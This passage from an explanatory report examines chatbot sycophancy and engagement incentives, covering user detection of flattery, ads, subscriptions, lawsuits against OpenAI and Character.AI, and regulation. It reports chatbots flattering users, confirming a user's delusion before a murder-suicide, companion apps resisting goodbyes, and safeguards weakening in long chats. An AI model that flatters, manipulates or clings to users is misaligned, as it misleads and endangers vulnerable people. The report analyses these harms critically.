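The estimates also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some people would have had the same symptoms without it, and may have received a helpful reply. The attachment figure is more relevant to commercial pressure, since a company can profit when customers prefer its product to other people. But the 0.15 per cent in one week could be the same very attached users every week or different ones, and the total over a year would be much higher if they were different.

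The figures are from autumn 2025, before OpenAI retired GPT-4o and before ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users, so today's rates could differ. OpenAI has since tried to help ChatGPT recognise risks of self-harm or violence that become clear only over time. Internal tests of everyday chats showed no meaningful preference between replies that used the resulting "safety summaries" and replies that didn't, so this protection apparently didn't lower most customers' approval.

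### How users catch a chatbot flattering them

Some customers investigate sycophancy themselves. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written between July and December 2025. They describe several methods of detection:

- Users notice stock praise, such as "Beautiful" or "Perfect", at the start of every answer.
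- They submit an idea they know is bad, or pretend to be somebody else.
- They compare the answer with other chatbots, books or a web search.
- They ask the same question in different ways and see whether the answer changes to suit them.

The woman with the dog coats could try the second method by saying the shop is her sister-in-law's idea and asking whether to lend her the money.

Users offered technical and homemade explanations for the flattery. Some thought closing offers such as "Would you like me to..." were there to increase engagement. Another user concluded that the system was optimised to agree with people instead of giving accurate information. These guesses resemble what the training experiments found, but users can't see how a company trained its model, and their memories of past versions may be unreliable. One recalled that the April release of GPT-4o was objective and that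 the flattery began after May, but OpenAI withdrew its most notoriously flattering version in April.

Many users instructed ChatGPT to be more critical. Others wanted affirmation, especially people who were isolated or dealing with trauma or mental illness. Noshin and colleagues therefore argue that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. Their evidence supports keeping chatbots comforting, but it is unclear how many of these users would object to a chatbot that comforted them without readily agreeing.

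About 9.5 per cent of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy, and 1.4 per cent mentioned addiction. The researchers got these figures by searching for posts with words related to flattery and then counting other words in them, so neither figure is a share of ChatGPT's users. The forum discussion also leaves out people who never noticed the sycophancy. Users' ratings of Claude suggest that such people exist, since those who adopted false beliefs still approved of the conversations.

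### Who can check the records

Anthropic and OpenAI have published the instructions they gave the models that classified the conversations, so outside researchers can apply the same tests to other conversations. Researchers can't repeat the companies' analyses, because the original conversations are private. So they have to trust that the sample was fair and that the models made few mistakes, and they can't look for problems the companies didn't think to measure.

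Public collections of chat logs are a poor substitute because, as *DelusionEval* (2026) points out, general-use collections don't capture the long conversations of vulnerable people, which matter most here. Donated logs can fill part of the gap, but few people want strangers to read their conversations from the worst weeks of their lives.

The companies could answer some questions without publishing any messages. OpenAI linked survey answers and conversation records to the same accounts, so it could check whether people with heightened attachment renewed their subscriptions more often than others. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, which protects users but makes it harder to study the same people over many years.

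Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories. They want the records to include borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. Researchers could then compare people who were harmed with people who had similar conversations but were not harmed.

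## Changing the incentive: advertising, liability and law

Sharing records would help researchers find harm, but companies would still earn more from products that please people. To change that, a company can alter how it charges, a court can make it pay for harm, and a legislature can restrict what it builds. All three have begun, but there is very little published evidence so far on whether they make chatbots flatter people less.

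### What an advertisement adds

ChatGPT's ads appear below its answers. OpenAI chooses them based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and her earlier responses to ads. By October 2026 the ads had reached 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to The Standard's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. In August the ads were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion.

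Advertising rewards engagement, and it can also give the company an interest in what the user decides. The woman with the dog coats might see an ad for shelving under ChatGPT's opinion of her planned shop, and she will buy shelves only if she opens the shop.

OpenAI's promises address both problems. It says that ads don't influence answers and that it doesn't optimise for time spent. But a company could keep the second promise and still try to make more people return each day, which was OpenAI's goal in October 2025.

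OpenAI also keeps ads away from users it believes are under 18, and from sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. This stops it from earning ad revenue directly from a distressing conversation, but it can still benefit indirectly, because someone who comes back every night for comfort will sometimes ask about recipes, where ads can appear. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* describes trials in which outside firms verify where the ads appear. These checks protect advertisers from embarrassing placements, but they don't test whether the answers have become more agreeable.

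In March 2026 OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected "consumer trust metrics" and that few users dismissed them. It gave no figures and didn't define the metrics. Trust is also a weak test of honesty, since the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment trusted the approving chatbot more. A stronger test would be to withhold ads from a random group of free users for a year, then compare how often the chatbot flattered users with and without ads.

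*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users can't check whether training has subtly favoured one product over another. Outsiders could ask the same questions through free and paid accounts and compare the recommendations. A difference would be a warning sign, but identical recommendations would not rule out favouritism, because both accounts may use the same model.

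### The case against ads, and the alternatives

Anthropic gives the example of a user who says she can't sleep. An assistant without ads would consider stress, habits and her bedroom, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell her. Anthropic accepts that ads users choose to see might avoid some of these problems, but it expects advertising to expand once a company depends on it. It has kept Claude free of ads, though this policy is a statement of intent rather than a guarantee, since Anthropic says it would explain its reasons if it ever had to revisit it.

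Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked on how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned in the week the company began testing ads. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports her departure, and DT Next's *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit* reprints her *New York Times* essay. Hitzig doesn't consider ads immoral, and she expects the first ones to follow OpenAI's rules. She worries that later ones won't, because the company is building a business with strong incentives to override those rules. She points to Facebook, which once promised users control of their data and a vote on policy, but gradually abandoned both promises.

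OpenAI's advertising has since expanded. In September 2026 it began testing agents sponsored by businesses. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) quotes an October announcement in which the company mentions finding "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers. This fits Hitzig's prediction, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has broken its promise about answers. She also suspects that the company already raises daily use by making its model more flattering. The reporting on HH and the 5 per cent goal makes that suspicion reasonable but doesn't prove it.

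Hitzig proposes other ways to keep chatbots cheap without leaving companies free to exploit what users tell them:

- **Cross-subsidy.** Businesses that use AI for work once done by employees would pay a surcharge to fund free access for everyone else, much as American telephone companies help to pay for rural service.
- **Binding oversight.** A board that included users' representatives would decide which conversations a company could use to target ads.
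- **Independent control of data.** A trust or cooperative would hold users' data and have a legal duty to act in their interests. In MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, members decide case by case whether researchers may use their health data.

A cross-subsidy comes closest to changing the reward for engagement, but its effect would depend on how the subsidy was calculated. A company paid for each daily user would still have the same reason to bring people back. The other two proposals would limit how well a company could target ads, but wouldn't stop it from training a chatbot to agree with people.

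### Do subscriptions remove the pressure to please?

Subscriptions reward a company for pleasing users so that they renew, rather than so that they send more messages. Suppose each message costs a company 0.2 cents to generate and earns 0.3 cents from ads. If flattery leads a user to send 100 more messages a month, the company makes an extra 10 cents. If she pays a flat fee instead, the same messages cost it 20 cents and bring in nothing. But if each renewal is worth $5 in profit, flattery still pays when it raises her chance of renewing by more than 4 percentage points.

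A flat fee therefore discourages a company from prolonging conversations for their own sake, and encourages it to make users want to remain customers. Good advice can make them want to stay, but so can attachment to the chatbot. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* reports that Character.AI, Replika and Nomi have offered longer memories to paid subscribers. Nomi and Replika have also sold extras such as "selfies" of the companion.

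OpenAI's history is evidence against the claim that subscriptions remove the pressure. It released HH and set its 5 per cent goal for daily users before it showed anyone an ad. According to the press account excerpted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, OpenAI hopes that letting people control ChatGPT's personality will keep them coming back. In his code red that December, Altman gave advertising lower priority than improving the chatbot.

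Free users matter to a subscription business because they may start paying. The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* cites estimates from early 2025 that only about 5 per cent of ChatGPT's users paid. With 1.2 billion weekly users, $1 billion a year in advertising comes to about 83 cents per user. A ChatGPT Go subscriber paying the American price of $8 a month brings in $96 a year. If one more user in a hundred subscribed at that price, OpenAI would gain about $1.15 billion a year, more than its ads were earning in August. The real gain would be smaller because Go costs less in some countries, but the wish to win subscribers could influence the chatbot's manner at least as much as the wish to show ads.

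Chatbots without ads aren't always frank either. Claude has no ads, yet Anthropic found that it was sycophantic in a quarter of conversations about relationships. No company has published a comparison of the same chatbot with and without ads, so the separate effect of advertising is unknown.

### Engagement as a product defect

A lawsuit can make a company pay for harm that doesn't appear in its usage figures. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), his parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August, accusing the company of making design choices that put engagement before safety.

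In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers rely mainly on product liability, the body of law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods. California law offers two ways to show that a design is defective. Either the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use, or the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. The lawyers claim both, and their allegations run as follows:

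1. OpenAI gave GPT-4o features that foster dependence, including a lasting memory, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy and a tendency to keep conversations going.
2. In May 2024 it replaced a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm with an instruction that it should not "change or quit the conversation".
3. A safer design was available, since ChatGPT already refused some other requests outright, such as those for copyrighted material.
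4. The design was a substantial factor in Adam's death.

The second allegation needs more evidence about motive. The same instructions, which the complaint quotes, also told the model to offer crisis resources and encourage people to seek support. A company might, out of kindness or on clinicians' advice, tell a chatbot to keep talking to a distressed person. Internal messages or A/B tests could show whether OpenAI wanted more engagement, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand them over.

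The lawyers have better support for the claim that long conversations are dangerous. On the day they filed the suit, OpenAI wrote that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. The complaint cites the GPT-5 system card, in which GPT-4o scored 73.5 per cent on conversations about self-harm instructions, compared with a perfect score on single messages. The two tests may have differed in difficulty as well as length. But if safeguards weaken over a long conversation, any feature that lengthens conversations adds to the risk, whatever the designers intended.

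### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its reply, summarised in Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company argues that he misused the product and broke its terms of service, which prohibit users from seeking advice about self-harm. It adds that the complaint quotes his chats selectively, that he had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began at age 11, and that he had described asking other people for help without success. The family's lawyer called the response disturbing and said Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

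The argument about misuse is weaker if the use was foreseeable, and OpenAI's later estimates suggest that conversations about suicide occur regularly on ChatGPT. The argument about causation is harder to answer, because suicide usually has several causes and a court can't observe what would have happened without the chatbot.

OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT isn't a product, a defence that would apply to many cases. It made this argument in October 2026, when it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If courts agree, plaintiffs will no longer be able to sue under strict liability, which requires them to prove a defect but not carelessness. They could still sue for negligence.

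Another federal judge in Florida had ruled partly the other way in May 2025, allowing most of a mother's suit against Character.AI's maker to proceed after the death of her 14-year-old son. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. The company later settled, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death.

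### Where the cases stand

On 3 February 2026, a judge combined Raine's case with 11 other suits against OpenAI and paused them all until a single judge could take them over, according to the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The order didn't decide whether GPT-4o was defective. OpenAI supported combining the cases, while the Raines and one other plaintiff opposed it.

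That other plaintiff represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. The suits over their deaths allege that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let a separate suit by Soelberg's estate continue alongside the state case. If the allegation is true, the market could not have protected Adams, because she was not the customer and could not have switched to a franker chatbot.

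On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes these suits as a use of consumer law. Such laws generally let a state act against misleading marketing without proving that the product caused a particular death. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families in several of these cases, announced three more suits in San Francisco.

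The effect of liability on a company's choices depends on how often the company has to pay. Suppose that each year a clingier design earns an extra 50 cents per user and seriously injures one user in a million, with damages of $10 million per injury. If the company paid for every injury, the design would cost it $10 per user and lose money. If only one injured person in fifty could prove their case, the cost would fall to 20 cents per user and the design would be profitable.

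Bankruptcy weakens the incentive further. The Chapter 11 filing by Character.AI's maker automatically paused most private claims against it. A company with few assets also can't pay large damages.

Companies have changed their products after being sued. Character.AI placed limits on minors, and OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18. Nobody has published a measurement of how much harm these changes prevented. They also had a commercial downside. In October 2025, Altman wrote that tighter restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable" for many users who had no mental health problems, and announced that OpenAI would relax the restrictions.

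### What the laws require

China has the broadest rules. Its interim measures on human-like AI services, which took effect in July 2026, set emotional boundaries and call on companies to prevent overdependence and the replacement of social contact, according to Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats*. The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 was more specific. It prohibited companies from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a design goal. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and barred emotional companions from obstructing a user who wanted to leave. The rule against obstruction would have covered the clingy goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in five companion apps.

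California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, relies more on information. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Its main duties are these:

- If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must give a "clear and conspicuous notification" that it is artificial.
- The operator must have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, which includes referring people to crisis services.
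- If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind her at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

People injured by a company's violation of the law can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An earlier version of the bill would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from offering rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging greater use. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill, so the law affects what users know but still lets companies train chatbots for engagement.

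The remaining duties may do little against flattery, since Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that knowing a reply comes from an AI doesn't weaken its influence. A teenager who talks to her companion for an hour every night would also never see a reminder that appears every three hours.

The US Federal Trade Commission has concentrated on finding out what companies do. In September 2025 it ordered seven of them, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. The orders are part of a study and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. They can still be useful, because the commission can compel companies to answer questions like those Georgetown Law published for policymakers. Two of the three people who wrote those questions are former senior officials of the commission.

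The European Union's AI Act bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban might apply to an extreme companion app, but a little unearned praise would rarely meet such a high standard. The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act that would deal with addictive design more directly. It doesn't yet impose duties, because the European Parliament and the member states would have to agree on it first.

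### Telling warmth from manipulation

A companion app might answer a goodbye with "I enjoyed talking to you, sleep well", "You're leaving already?" or "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." Most people would allow the first reply, and many would object to the second. The third contains no emotional language, but it kept people in the conversation longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment.

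A rule against emotional wording would therefore prohibit some kindness and miss the most effective tactic. Legislators could instead prohibit companies from designing products to create dependence, as China's draft did. Such a ban works against a written plan, such as Ani's reported instructions, but is hard to apply to a chatbot that became clingy in training because clingy replies scored well. A rule based on results would cover that case too, but regulators would have to show that the app caused the dependence, and lonely people may use companions heavily for other reasons.

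A chatbot's behaviour is easiest to regulate after the user has made her wishes clear. If she says goodbye, cancels her subscription or asks for honest criticism, a regulator can compare the chatbot's response with her request without deciding how much warmth is healthy. A rule based on that comparison would not cover most everyday flattery, because users like the woman with the dog coats never asked for it to stop.

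### Objections to regulation

In the United States, the strongest legal objection to regulation is that it restricts free speech. A law requiring chatbots to be less affectionate would regulate what they say, and a government allowed to forbid praise for a business plan might later forbid praise for a political party. Supporters of regulation can reply that requiring companies to let users leave, or to disclose what they train their models to maximise, doesn't favour any opinion. The constitutional question is still open because the judge in the Character.AI case declined to settle it so early in the proceedings.

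Others object that adults should be free to buy a doting companion. Altman has described OpenAI's policy as treating "adult users like adults". This is a good argument against banning affectionate companions, but a weaker one against rules that protect an adult's decision to stop using them. It also depends on companies being able to tell who is an adult. The Raines' lawyers complain that OpenAI's parental controls work only if parents find them and switch them on.

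Enforcement is difficult too. Regulators can't find out what a model was rewarded for in training by talking to the finished product, and a company can call its measure of engagement a measure of satisfaction. Small developers can build companions from freely available models and sell them from another country. But regulators can test behaviour directly. A consumer agency could repeat De Freitas and colleagues' audit of how companion apps respond to goodbyes every year at little cost.

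To comply with a duty to detect dependence, a company has to monitor intimate conversations more closely. If dependence is rare, many of the users it flags will not be dependent. An app could avoid both problems by offering everyone an easy exit and a limit on notifications, without trying to identify who is dependent.

### Paying for benefits that come later

Several proposals would change the number that companies try to raise. One is delayed ratings, where a company would ask people weeks or months later whether the advice had helped. The woman with the dog coats could then answer after she had paid some rent. The company would also have to ask people who had stopped using the product, as the following invented figures show. Each version of the chatbot starts with 1,000 users.

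| After three months | Frank version | Flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| Still use it | 900 | 800 |
| Of these, say the advice helped | 630 (70%) | 600 (75%) |
| Have quit | 100 | 200 |
| Of these, say the advice helped | 40 (40%) | 20 (10%) |
| All users who say the advice helped | 67% | 62% |

A survey of current customers would favour the flattering version, because the people it had served worst would already have left. Delayed ratings can also be inaccurate, because people forget advice, blame it for bad luck or defend a decision they can't undo. Companies would have to wait months for each result, so they might prefer to use the ratings as an occasional check on faster measures.

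Published sycophancy tests could help customers sooner by letting them compare products, which the economic models assume they can do. Georgetown Law lists seven existing tests and studies, including DarkBench, which tests for manipulative design patterns, and GlazeBench, which tests for flattery. It suggests asking companies which tests they run before a release and whether they will publish them.

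Once a score affects sales, companies have a reason to train for the test. An independent tester could reduce this problem by keeping some of the questions secret and replacing them regularly. The test would also have to cover long relationships. Help Net Security notes that current safety benchmarks check for prohibited statements and don't measure how a system affects someone over weeks or months. It concludes that better measurement must come before other remedies. This is largely right for gradual harms such as dependence, but a regulator doesn't need months of data to see that an app has ignored a user's goodbye.

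Companies could also link managers' pay to these results. Georgetown Law asks whether firms include sycophancy in their performance indicators for employees and teams. If a product manager's bonus depended partly on what users thought of the advice a year later, she would have a personal reason to reject a version that won its A/B test through flattery.
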